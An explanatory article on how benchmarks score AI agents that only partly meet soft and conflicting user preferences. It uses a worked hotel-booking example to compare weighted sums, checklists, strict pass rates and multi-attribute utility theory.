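# Scoring how well AI agents satisfy soft and conflicting user preferences

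## What does it mean to satisfy a preference partly?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a user, such as booking a trip or buying a laptop. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools for searching, filling in forms and paying. Users usually have several wishes about the result. Someone booking a hotel may insist on a price limit, prefer a quiet room and think a gym would be nice, but often no hotel in town offers all three. To measure how well the agent served its user, researchers need a way to score a result that only partly meets these wishes.

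Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Simulated travel agencies and online shops are popular settings because a program can look up what each hotel or product offers.

### Requirements, wishes and degrees

A *hard constraint* is a requirement that an outcome must meet to be acceptable. A *soft preference* is a wish that improves the outcome if it is met, but that the user can live without. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of trips to US national parks, uses hard constraints to filter trips and soft preferences to rank those that remain. A trip might be ruled out for exceeding a $3,000 budget or putting more than two people in a room. If the user also lists five features they would like, such as a spa, a pool and an in-room kitchen, a trip with three of them ranks above a trip with one. Agents did markedly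 better on the hard constraints. The share of tasks on which they met every hard constraint was about 20 percentage points higher than the share on which they suggested a trip in the best tenth of the feasible ones.

Counting features treats each preference as either met or unmet. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark in which agents shop and book travel for simulated users, instead uses a scoring function that rates how well an outcome meets each preference. This rating, the *degree of satisfaction*, ranges from 0 to 1. For example, a pair of running shoes gets one rating for the preference for white shoes and another for the preference for a price under $80.

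A score strictly between 0 and 1 can mean two different things. The outcome may partly meet the preference, as when a user wants a hotel near the station and gets one that is a longish walk away. Or the outcome may fail the preference entirely, but the user doesn't mind very much. *ACCORD* uses partial scores in the second way. One simulated shopper wants a protein powder without genetically modified ingredients, and the scenario sets the shopper's satisfaction at 4 out of 10 if the agent can't find one. This 0.4 reflects the shopper's tolerance, which has the same effect as a lower weight. A preference that scores 0.4 when unmet and 1 when met can change the total by only 0.6, so it ranks outcomes exactly as a yes-or-no preference with 0.6 of the usual weight would.

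Partial credit also raises every agent's score. In *ACCORD*'s travel tasks, an unmet soft preference still earns between 0.3 and 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model and the strongest of the five tested, scored 0.884 on preferences the user would not bend on and 0.928 on soft ones. But if unmet soft preferences earned 0.5 on average, meeting both kinds equally often would have given it 0.942 on the soft ones, so it probably met them slightly less often.

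A *judge*, which is a person or language model, assigns these numbers by marking each *criterion*, a single item such as "breakfast included". For facts in a database, a short program can do the job, as it does for *ACCORD*'s flights and hotels. For its shopping tasks, *ACCORD* uses a language model, because an exact text comparison would reject a shirt in "x-large" when the user had asked for "XL". Other qualities have no database entry, such as how tiring, rushed or uncomfortable an itinerary would be. To rate these, *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses four language models, which each go through the itinerary activity by activity from the traveller's point of view, and takes the median of their ratings.

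### One trip, three bookings

Suppose a user wants a quiet hotel near the station, with breakfast and a gym. Quiet matters most to the user and the gym least. An evaluator expresses this with *weights*, numbers for how much each preference counts in the total score. Quiet gets 0.45, the location 0.25, breakfast 0.20 and the gym 0.10. Three agents each book a different hotel within the budget.

| Booking | Quiet (0.45) | Near station (0.25) | Breakfast (0.20) | Gym (0.10) | Weighted sum | Plain average | Worst-met preference |
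|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0.65** | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | **0.75** | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.5** |

Hotel A is silent and serves breakfast, but it is far from the station and has no gym. Hotel B is near the station, serves breakfast and has a gym, but it is noisy at night. Hotel C is middling on all four. It gets some street noise, is a fifteen-minute walk from the station, serves coffee and a roll for breakfast, and has one treadmill.

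The weighted sum multiplies each degree by its weight and adds up the results. A gets 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65, B gets 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55, and C, which half-meets every preference, gets 0.50, so A wins. If the evaluator takes an unweighted average instead, B wins because it meets three of the four preferences. If the evaluator scores each booking by its worst-met preference, reasoning that one bad failure can spoil a stay, C wins with 0.5 because A and B each fail at least one preference completely.

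No booking meets every preference, so a rule that gives credit only for complete success would score all three at zero. In any pair of bookings, each is better than the other on some preference, so neither *dominates* the other by doing at least as well on every preference and better on at least one. In practice, this is what it means for preferences to *conflict*, and it is why the winner can depend on the scoring rule.

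The degrees of satisfaction matter as much as the rule for combining them. A judge gave C 0.5 for each of its four middling features, such as "some street noise." A more lenient judge might have given each 0.7, and C would then have won the weighted sum, 0.70 to 0.65, with no change to the hotel itself. Evaluators can argue about weights without noticing that the degrees have already decided the result.

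### Looking aligned

An agent is *aligned* with its user when it acts as the user would want. No instrument measures this directly, so researchers report a *metric*, a rule that turns outcomes into a number, which is at best an estimate of alignment. Some still describe their results in terms of alignment. *UserBench* (2025), an earlier test with simulated travellers, reports that models gave answers fully aligned with all of a user's intents only 20% of the time on average. *Trip+*, by Chen and colleagues, counts a broken hard constraint as a failure of the request and a violated soft preference as a failure of "profile alignment". The model with the best overall plans, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.90 on the hard constraints of its valid plans and 0.64 on the soft preferences.

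An agent *looks aligned*, then, if it scores high on a metric that stands in for what the user wants. Anyone using the phrase needs to name the metric. Claude Sonnet 4.5's bookings on *ACCORD*'s travel tasks satisfied preferences to an average degree of 0.81, but they satisfied all of them in only 21% of scenarios. Each scenario has about eleven preferences, so an agent that misses one or two each time will have a high average but almost never satisfy them all. In the hotel example, each of the three agents looks best aligned under a different rule.

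How well any of these metrics reflects user satisfaction is still partly an open question. *ACCORD* relies on simulated users and warns that gains on it may not carry over to the satisfaction of real users, who are noisier. Chen and colleagues likewise do not regard their simulated travellers' ratings as a substitute for human feedback.

To find out how much two metrics disagree, researchers let each of them put the same agents in order and compute a *rank correlation* between the orders. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. There are two common versions. Kendall's τ goes through all pairs of agents, subtracts the number of pairs on which the orders disagree from the number on which they agree, and divides by the number of pairs. Spearman's ρ uses the difference *d* between an agent's two ranks. For *n* agents and no ties,

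ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The weighted sum ranks the bookings A, B, C. The plain average puts B first and ties A and C. If a coin toss breaks the tie in A's favour, the order is B, A, C. The two orders agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

Chen and colleagues use Spearman's ρ to check whether their four judges produce similar rankings. This is a sensible check, but two metrics can have a high ρ and still disagree on the winner. With ten agents, two rankings that differ only in swapping first and second place have a ρ of 0.988. A high ρ can therefore badly mislead someone who wants to pick a single agent.

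### An older version of the problem

Computer scientists were scoring partly satisfied preferences long before language-model agents existed. In the satisfiability problem, a program has a list of *clauses*, simple logical statements such as "x or y", and looks for a way to set the variables true or false so that every clause holds. *Solving Problems with Hard and Soft Constraints Using a Stochastic Algorithm* (Jiang, Kautz and Selman, 1995) points out that many practical problems are different. An airline timetable, for instance, has some conditions that must hold and others that may be broken, and often no solution meets them all. The paper therefore gives each clause a weight, and the program looks for the true/false settings that minimize the total weight of the violated clauses.

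They kept the hard constraints hard by giving each one more weight than all the soft ones together. The four hotel wishes have weights that sum to 1, so the budget could get a weight of 1.01. A hotel that meets every wish but exceeds the budget then gets a penalty of 1.01, while a hotel within the budget that fails on every wish gets a penalty of 1, so meeting the wishes can never make up for exceeding the budget.

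The modern form of this idea is *weighted partial MaxSAT*, in which all hard clauses must hold and the solver minimises the total weight of the soft clauses that fail. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) uses it to encode what users want, and gives a small example. The hard clauses are "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₂, or x₃". The soft clauses are "not x₁", with weight 1, and "not x₃", with weight 3. Making only x₁ true satisfies both hard clauses and breaks the soft clause with weight 1. Making only x₂ and x₃ true also satisfies the hard clauses but breaks the soft clause with weight 3, so the first solution is the best available, even though it leaves one preference unmet.

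In the same terms, hotel A has a penalty of 0.35 because it fails the wishes about the station and the gym, and hotel B has a penalty of 0.45 because it is noisy. Hotel C is harder to score because it half-meets every wish, and a clause can only be true or false. Somebody must first decide whether "fairly quiet" counts as quiet. If half-met wishes count as failed, C's penalty is 1 and it comes last. If they count as satisfied, its penalty is 0 and it comes first. This can be solved by splitting each wish into two clauses with half the weight each, such as "at least fairly quiet" and "very quiet". C's penalty is then 0.50, and the ranking again matches that of the weighted sum. The logic can therefore handle partial satisfaction, but only after a person has defined the levels.

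Preferences can also be ranked in a strict order of priority instead of being weighted and added up. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026), which describes a system that translates everyday descriptions of planning problems into mathematics, covers both methods. Under the strict order, preferences fall into tiers, and the solver uses a lower tier only to choose among solutions that are equally good on the higher ones. If quiet is alone in the top tier, hotel A wins whatever the other hotels offer, and if the station is, hotel B wins.

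A large weight can make a soft preference act almost like a hard rule. Some nurse rosters that Goel and colleagues took from an older collection give requests weights of 1, 2, 3 or 100. Breaking 33 requests of weight 3 adds a penalty of 99, which is less than the penalty for breaking one request of weight 100. In a small ward, a request of weight 100 is therefore in effect a rule, even though it is formally soft.

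### Why there is no neutral score

Evaluators can assess agents in three broad ways. With a *checklist*, a judge marks the outcome against separate criteria and a formula combines the marks. In *pairwise judgment*, a judge compares two outcomes and says which is better overall. In *utility aggregation*, an explicit function builds or combines numbers that represent how good an outcome is for a person, all preferences considered.

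Each of these methods assumes a view on how much of one preference may be traded for another, so none simply measures what the user wants. In the hotel example, quiet has a weight of 0.45 and nearness to the station 0.25, so a full point of quiet is worth 1.8 points of nearness. The plain average trades all preferences one to one, so a gym makes up for a sleepless night. Scoring by the worst-met preference allows no such exchange, and would rank hotel C above even a hotel that was perfect in three respects and scored 0.4 in the fourth. A judge who compares A and B as wholes needs no formula, but a verdict for A still implies an unwritten rate at which quiet was worth more than the station and the gym together. A utility function writes the rate down, which lets people argue about it but doesn't ensure that it matches the user's own.

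One way to avoid the issue is to use tasks in which preferences don't conflict. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated marketplaces where exactly one product meets every hard requirement and is also the best on every stated preference. The scoring needs no weights, because any other purchase is a mistake however the preferences are weighted. This works well for testing whether sponsored listings and similar sales tactics mislead agents, but it can't measure which agent makes better compromises.

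The agents still made compromises. On the five hardest tasks, Li and colleagues gave an agent two preferences for a product, such as low weight and long battery life in a laptop, and changed only the order in which the request named them. The agent never found the ideal product among more than 2,000, so it had to choose from the few it had inspected. It bought the inspected product that was best on the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. The users had not asked for either preference to take priority. An agent with that habit might well book different hotels for someone who writes "quiet and near the station" and someone who writes "near the station and quiet".

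## How does a checklist turn preferences into a score?

Scoring with a checklist, also called a rubric, means writing criteria, marking the agent's work against them and combining the marks. Small decisions at each step can change the score a lot for the same work.

### Writing the criteria

Each criterion should cover one thing. If it reads "quiet and near the station", a judge has no good answer for a quiet hotel far from the station. *CodeIF* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which models write code under about 13 instructions at a time, breaks each request down into items that a judge can answer with yes or no. On a sample of 150 cases, the marks from its judge, a version of GPT-4, correlated with human experts' marks at 0.87, while the experts' marks correlated with each other at 0.85.

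When a judge scores several criteria together, an impression of one may affect the scores for the others. For example, a hotel's lovely photos might raise its score for breakfast. To reduce this risk, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software toolkit for checklist scoring, sends each criterion to the judge as a separate question.

To score a vague preference, a checklist needs thresholds. In the travel benchmark *Trip+*, Chen and colleagues turn a preference for a relaxed trip into several rules. One gives full marks to a plan with at most three attractions on its busiest day, half marks for four and none for five or more. For a traveller who wants value for money, a hotel gets full marks if its nightly price is no higher than the city's median, half marks up to the 75th percentile and none above that. The agent sees the traveller's profile but not the rules. The cut-offs are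 sensible, but another evaluator could easily have chosen different ones.

Writing checklists takes time. For *PPT-EVAL*, a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint editing tasks, Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) had language models draft the checklists. Six people then revised them, testing them on imagined attempts at various stages of completion. The checklists still took about 150 hours of human work.

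### Pass, fail or something in between

A judge can mark a criterion as pass or fail, use three levels (1, 0.5 and 0), or give any number from 0 to 1. Converting half marks to pass or fail can change the score drastically. Hotel C, for example, meets none of the four criteria if 0.5 counts as a fail, but all four if it counts as a pass.

Some benchmarks convert partial verdicts into all-or-nothing scores. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research reports written by agents, has its judge choose between "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", then counts "partially satisfied" as a failure. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) ranks language models as judges by how well their verdicts on agents' tool use match a program's. When it converted half marks, it counted each one as agreeing with the program. The rankings before and after were practically unrelated, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.03.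 GPT-5.4, which had given half marks 28.2% of the time, gained 11.9 percentage points. The paper concludes that half marks carry information about a judge's uncertainty. That may be true, but this conversion rewarded judges for giving half marks, which alone could have changed the ranking.

Benchmarks usually drop half marks because judges disagree about them. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), another benchmark of research reports, measured how well three model judges agreed with human markers. It used macro F1, which averages agreement over the possible verdicts and equals 1 when all marks match. The judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 with pass/fail marks and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels. *ResearchRubrics* argues that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating good reports from bad ones any better. *DRBench Pro* also found that agreement was higher with pass/fail marks for all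 three of its judges.

This comparison is biased toward pass/fail marking, though. When the evaluator merges two of the three verdicts, markers who agreed before still agree, and some who disagreed now agree too. One would therefore expect higher agreement even if the middle verdict had been useful.

The meaning of the third verdict also matters. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on writing software specifications, uses it to separate answers that contradict a criterion from answers that merely fail to meet it. Pairs of model judgments agreed 92.3% of the time with three verdicts, only slightly less often than with two (94.1%). A judge can point to a contradiction in the text, but "partially satisfied" is harder to identify unless the evaluator has set thresholds, as Chen and colleagues did.

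Finer scales can also lower agreement, but they don't always. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark 100 chatbot conversations. It matched the reference answer 87% of the time on the one pass/fail criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time on the four graded ones, though 85% to 93% of its graded marks were within one step. Their toolkit leaves out continuous marks, and they note that models asked for decimals may still return whole numbers, with many ties. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models and people agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10, with 0 to 100 in between.

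A program avoids these disagreements because it gives the same mark every time. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) uses programs to check 36 kinds of constraint on a text, such as its length or the words it must contain. Each program returns a pass/fail mark and a continuous one. If the target is 50 words, a text of 48 fails but gets about 0.96 on the continuous scale. The two marks can give very different impressions. On a constraint about using unique words, the average continuous mark was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of texts passed.

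Programs check only what their programmers thought to check. One of Vasileva's constraints required blocks of computer code, and the blocks were empty in 82.4% of the answers that passed. A check against a hotel database can fail in the same way if the database lists a gym but the hotel has only a room with one broken exercise bike.

A language model can judge more than whether a box is ticked, and it can be about as consistent as a person. In *SLR-Eval*, a single model judgment agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, and the two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6%. But agreement among models can't replace this kind of check against people. When researchers in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified a checklist's wording without using any human marks, the model judges agreed more with each other on a set of summaries, but no more with the human experts.

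Judges also differ in how high they score the same work. When Rao and Callison-Burch scored three research agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's agent 0.62 and Gemini 3 Flash gave it 0.77 for the same reports. Both judges ranked the three agents in the same order. So a score of 0.77 from one judge may be no better than 0.62 from another, even if each judge ranks agents sensibly.

### Combining the marks

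Suppose an agent has done *m* tasks. Task *i* has *nᵢ* preferences, and *sᵢⱼ* is the mark for preference *j* on that task. *Average satisfaction* is the average mark within each task, averaged over the tasks:

average satisfaction = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (1/*nᵢ*) Σⱼ *sᵢⱼ*

The *strict pass rate* replaces the inner average with a product:

strict pass rate = (1/*m*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *sᵢⱼ*

With pass/fail marks, the product is 1 if the agent met every preference and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of tasks with a perfect result. The formula makes little sense with half marks. Hotel C's four marks of 0.5 multiply to 0.0625, which is neither a pass/fail result nor a useful measure of the booking's quality.

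To let some preferences count for more and to deduct points for faults, an evaluator can use a *normalised weighted sum*. Rao and Callison-Burch give this version for a single task:

score = clip(Σⱼ *wⱼsⱼ* / *W₊*)

Here *wⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j*, which is negative for a fault, and *W₊* is the sum of the positive weights. "Clip" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. The four hotel weights add up to 1, so hotel A still gets 0.65. Suppose the evaluator deducts 0.30 each for booking a non-refundable room without asking and for giving the hotel the wrong arrival date. If the agent that booked A made the first mistake, its score falls to 0.35. If the agent that booked B made both, the sum is 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05, which is clipped to 0.

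Clipping negative scores to 0 keeps scores easy to read, but it hides how bad the worst results are. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi dialect and culture, deliberately allows negative scores, on the grounds that a wrong answer padded with fabrications is worse than an unhelpful one. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) deducts points for some errors but doesn't let the total fall below 0. On some of its criteria, an omission earns nothing and an error loses half a criterion's points. One answer met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 2.5/7, or 35.71 out of 100. If the three omissions had been errors, it would have scored 14.29.

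The wording of a criterion can change the score. Suppose the evaluator also cares about hidden fees, and hotel A has none. If the criterion is "no hidden fees", with a weight of 0.5, A scores (0.65 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.77. If it is "has hidden fees", with a weight of −0.5, A loses nothing and stays at 0.65. Within one task, the hotels stay in the same order as long as no score is clipped, because every score shifts in the same way. But averages over tasks with differently worded checklists become hard to compare. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, therefore also reports scores adjusted for the lowest result each checklist allows. If the evaluator rescales the scores from the second wording so that the lowest possible score, −0.5, becomes 0 and the highest stays at 1, A again gets about 0.77.

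Sometimes a judge can't tell whether the agent met a criterion. If hotel A's listing doesn't mention a gym, the evaluator can count the gym as missing, which leaves A at 0.65, or drop the criterion and divide by the remaining weight, which gives 0.65/0.90 ≈ 0.72. Dropping the criterion favours hotels that don't disclose what they lack, though it seems fairer.

### The arithmetic of strictness

Strict pass rates fall quickly as the list of preferences grows. If an agent meets each of ten preferences 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all ten 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. To reach a strict pass rate of 90%, it would have to meet each preference about 99% of the time.

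Whether an agent's misses are independent of one another greatly affects its strict pass rate. An agent that meets every preference on 90% of tasks and none on the rest meets each preference 90% of the time, and its strict pass rate is 90%. An agent that misses exactly one preference on every task, a different one each time, can have the same average satisfaction but a strict pass rate of zero.

Vasileva gave 15 models short writing tasks with one to twelve constraints, such as an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e" and with no word longer than eight letters. The study measured the share of constraints met and the strict pass rate, which is the share of tasks in which a model met every constraint. The share of constraints met started at about 72% and shrank by roughly 8% of its value with each added constraint. At eight constraints, the models met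 40.7% of the constraints but had a strict pass rate of only 5.7%. The strict pass rate of GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Newer models may well do better, but missing one constraint will still fail the whole task under the strict measure.

The strict pass rate can be as high as 5.7% because 40.7% is an average over very unequal models. If every model met each constraint independently 40.7% of the time, all eight would hold in fewer than 0.1% of tasks. If half the models met each constraint 80% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, the average would be about the same, but the strict pass rate would be around 8%, nearly all of it from the stronger half. Within a single answer, the failures were close to independent. The main exceptions were constraints that depended on the same feature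 of the text, such as the number of sentences.

A program had also removed combinations of constraints that it recognised as impossible to meet together. The low pass rates therefore came from the models' mistakes, not from conflicts like the one in the hotel example, where no booking could have passed.

Models differed in whether their failures were concentrated in the same answers or spread across many. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of all constraints but met every constraint in only 12.4% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro met slightly fewer constraints, 42.1%, but met every constraint in 39.4% of tasks. It ranked third of the 15 models on the strict pass rate and eleventh on the average share of constraints met.

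Yan and colleagues found a similar split among the older models they tested on code. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average satisfaction, 0.821 against 0.727 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude had the higher strict pass rate, 44.4% against 41.4%. Each task had about 13 instructions. If failures on them were independent, these averages would imply strict pass rates of about 8% for DeepSeek and 2% for Claude. Both models' failures must therefore have been heavily concentrated in certain tasks, Claude's more than DeepSeek's.

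### Designs that limit distortion

A plain average gives more weight to whatever the evaluator happened to split into many criteria. In *Trip+*, a traveller's comfort and pace can trigger many rules, such as those on daily start times, rest breaks and long transfers, while the choice between train and plane may trigger only one. Chen and colleagues therefore sort the rules into four families: comfort and pace, transport, budget, and interests. They average the marks within each family, then average the four family scores. Suppose a plan fails all eight comfort rules but passes the single rule in each of the other families. A plain average would give it 3/11, or 0.27, while the two-step average would give it 0.75.

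The two-step average stops families with many checks from dominating the score, but it also gives every family equal weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored only 0.39 on comfort and pace, and 99% of its valid plans were too dense, short of rest or otherwise badly paced. Its overall score on soft preferences was still 0.64, because comfort counts for only a quarter of the total when all four families apply. A traveller who mainly wants a rest might find the comfort score more informative. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, instead gives each category a fixed weight chosen by finance experts. The checks within a category share its weight, so adding more checks doesn't make the category count for more.

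A plan can match a user's preferences and still be useless because it breaks a hard constraint, as when a traveller misses the train to a hotel they would have liked. *WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 150 trips in five European cities, therefore scores soft constraints only on plans that meet every hard one. Its hard constraints concern timing, such as opening hours and timed museum tickets. Its soft constraints require the agent to work out the right prices and pick the hotel that matches the user's wishes.

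Under this rule, each agent's soft score comes from a different set of tasks. When the test gave agents the information as text, Gemini 2.5 Pro met 83.19% of the soft constraints and Claude Opus 4.5 met 73.22%, but Gemini's score covers only the 12 trips (8%) for which it produced a workable plan, while Claude's covers 32 (21.33%). Gemini's 12 trips were probably easier than average, since the share of workable plans across all models fell from 36.3% on trips with six or seven hard constraints to about 3% on trips with ten or more. Counting unworkable plans as zero reverses their order, giving Claude a soft score of 0.156 and Gemini 0.067. GPT-5.2 met a slightly higher share of soft constraints than the human participants (85.34% to 84.76%), but it produced workable plans for only 32.67% of the trips, compared with their 77.86% on a sample of 30.

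*Trip+* has a milder form of the problem, because it scores preferences only when the agent correctly chooses to respond with a plan. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest score on soft preferences, 0.66, but chose the right kind of response only 56% of the time. An evaluator can compare two agents more fairly on the tasks that both completed, or report the share of usable plans next to the soft score.

Gandhi and colleagues draw a line within the checklist itself. They call a criterion *critical* if it concerns the core of the task and *non-critical* if it is desirable but secondary, such as consistent formatting. If *c* is the average mark on the critical criteria and *n* the average on the others, the score is

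max(0, *c* − 0.3 × (1 − *n*)).

Failing every non-critical criterion thus lowers the score by at most 0.3, and meeting them all can't make up for failing the critical ones. If quiet is the only critical criterion for the hotel user, A gets 1 − 0.3 × ⅔ = 0.80, C gets 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35, and B gets 0, despite its gym, breakfast and perfect location.

Gandhi and colleagues chose this formula over the rule in *Mind2Web 2*, an earlier benchmark for web-search agents. Under that rule, the score is zero if any critical criterion fails, and otherwise it is the average of the non-critical criteria. They found that this often gave zero to attempts that had made real progress. In the hotel example, A passes on quiet but gets only 0.33, because quiet is a critical criterion and doesn't count toward the average. If the evaluator counts C's half mark for quiet as a pass, C gets 0.50 and beats A, even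 though A is quieter.

Some criteria matter only if the outcome meets another one first. Take a user who wants breakfast included in the price and served before seven. A hotel that serves breakfast at six but charges extra for it would get one point out of two on a plain average. Yan and colleagues use a score that multiplies each mark by the marks of its prerequisites before taking the average:

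(1/*n*) Σⱼ (*sⱼ* × Πₖ *sₖ*), where *k* runs over the prerequisites of *j*.

If "served before seven" has "included in the price" as its prerequisite, the hotel scores zero. On the coding tasks, applying prerequisites lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.821 to 0.764 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.727 to 0.692. DeepSeek-V3 lost more but stayed ahead. Prerequisites account for only a small part of the difference between its average score and its strict pass rate.

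### Strict scoring or partial credit

The case for strict scoring is that one mistake can make the whole result useless. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) give legal templates, output that another program has to read, and safety rules as examples in *MDP-GRPO*, a paper on training models to follow several instructions at once. Similarly, a plane ticket with the wrong passenger's name is useless even if the date, route and seat are all correct, which would earn it 75% under partial scoring. Vasileva also calls strict checking essential, and warns that continuous marks can overstate success by up to 50 percentage points.

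Another advantage of strict scoring is that the pass rate doesn't depend on how an evaluator splits or weights the criteria. Splitting "breakfast and a gym" into two criteria may change the average score, but it doesn't change the strict pass rate, because the agent has to provide both either way.

These arguments work best for requirements. Applied to soft preferences, a strict pass rate imposes an all-or-nothing rule that the user never made. A hotel that lacks only a gym scores zero, the same as one that is noisy, remote and without breakfast. The strict rate also puts users who say more about what they want at a disadvantage, since each extra wish can only lower the agent's chance of a perfect result.

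Partial credit distinguishes near misses from complete failures, which helps when few agents succeed outright. In the PowerPoint tasks of Gandhi and colleagues, the larger of two OpenCUA models finished 28% of the tasks and the smaller finished 24%. Their average scores, 0.42 and 0.36, suggest that the larger model also got further on the tasks it didn't finish. That progress is useful if the user can complete the slides by hand.

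But an average of 0.5 could come from an agent that completes half of its tasks perfectly and fails the rest completely, or from one that leaves every task half done. Checklist scores are also less reliable for partly completed tasks. Gandhi and colleagues had people prepare attempts at four levels of completion and checked whether the scores fell in the expected range. The scores did so for all attempts with no progress and 89% of perfect attempts, but for only 44% of attempts with some progress and 62% with significant progress.

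The choice can even change which version of the same model looks better. On the 30 hardest PowerPoint tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 finished 35% with an average score of 0.48 when it used the screen and mouse, and 30% with an average of 0.61 when it edited the files through code. The difference in finished tasks is only one or two out of 30, so it could easily be luck. For a user willing to tidy up the slides afterwards, the version that works through code looks better.

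## When may success on one preference make up for failure on another?

A weighted sum allows *compensation*, meaning that success on any preference can make up for failure on any other. This is why hotel A ranks first despite being far from the station and having no gym. Some users would be happy with that trade, but others would hate needing a taxi every day. Researchers in *multi-attribute utility theory*, a branch of decision theory from the mid-20th century, work out when a sum can represent a person's preferences and what to use when it can't.

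### When preferences add up

In the late 19th century, economists usually valued a basket of goods by adding up the values of the items. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace doubts about this method back to Irving Fisher in 1892. Some goods are *complements*, like left and right shoes, and are worth more together. Others are *substitutes*, like apples and pears, and each is worth less to someone who already has plenty of the other. In both cases, the value of one item depends on the others, so adding up separate values gives the wrong total.

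The condition of *conjoint independence* excludes such cases. It applies to choice under certainty, where the user knows exactly what each option offers. If two options share some features, the user's preference between them must not depend on what those features are. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) call this condition "preferential independence" in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, the manuscript of the field's standard textbook.

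An evaluator can use two questions to test whether a weighted sum can represent a user's preferences. The user first chooses between a quiet hotel far from the station and a noisy one next to it, both with breakfast, and then chooses again with breakfast at neither. In a weighted sum, breakfast adds the same amount to both hotels' scores, so removing it can't change which hotel scores higher. But a user who would then eat at a station café might well switch from the quiet hotel to the noisy one, and no set of weights can reproduce both answers.

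Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, showed that the condition is also sufficient if at least three features matter and preferences meet a few technical requirements, such as continuity. A person who passes every test of this kind has preferences that some sum represents:

*V* = *v*₁(*x*₁) + *v*₂(*x*₂) + … + *vₙ*(*xₙ*)

Here *xᵢ* is the level of feature *i*, such as the distance to the station, and *vᵢ* turns that level into points. In a checklist, *vᵢ* is the weight times the degree of satisfaction.

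With two features, the condition requires only that a quieter hotel is better at any distance and a nearer one is better at any noise level. With a third feature, it also restricts trade-offs. For example, the extra distance a user would walk for a quieter room must be the same with and without breakfast.

A weighted sum can rank options wrongly when either of two features would meet the same need, because it counts that need twice. Suppose a user wants a quiet hotel that is easy to reach, and either a nearby station or free parking is enough. Parking then matters a lot if the station is far away and not at all if it is near. An evaluator who overlooks this might assign weights of 0.35 to the station, 0.35 to parking and 0.30 to quiet. A noisy hotel with both the station and parking would score 0.70, while a quiet hotel with only the station would score 0.65. The user would prefer the quiet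 one, since parking is useless to someone who arrives by train.

The evaluator can repair this checklist by merging the two criteria into "easy to reach by train or car", with a weight of 0.35. The quiet hotel still scores 0.65, and the noisy one drops to 0.35. But to spot the overlap, the evaluator has to know why the user wants each feature, and a list of wishes rarely includes the reasons. Most checklists for AI agents rely on independence, often implicitly, as Fishburn (1965) observed of most procedures for rating people and products on several criteria in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*.

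### When the outcome is uncertain

Sometimes the agent can't know what the user will get. Suppose two hotels assign rooms at check-in, and each has two equally likely outcomes. At the first, the user gets either a quiet room with a view or a noisy room without one. At the second, the user gets either a quiet room without a view or a noisy room with one. Both hotels offer a 50% chance of quiet and a 50% chance of a view, and they differ only in whether the quiet room is the one with the view.

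A sum gives both hotels the same expected score. A user who dreads getting neither feature would prefer the second, and a user who thinks they couldn't enjoy a view without a good night's sleep might prefer the first. Fishburn proved that if a person is indifferent between the gambles in certain pairs of this kind, a sum can represent their utility under risk. This condition, *additive independence*, is stricter than conjoint independence, so a sum may perfectly fit a user's choices between known rooms but not their choices between gambles. *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, a set of engineering course notes, recommends the additive form when there is little uncertainty, and as a first approximation in complex problems.

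The same problem arises in benchmarks even if every booking is certain, because evaluators average scores over tasks. With two equally weighted preferences, an agent that meets both on half of its tasks and neither on the rest averages 0.5, as does an agent that meets exactly one on every task. But a user with a single task is choosing between an even chance of both or neither and the certainty of one, and has no particular reason to be indifferent.

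### A formula that lets preferences interact

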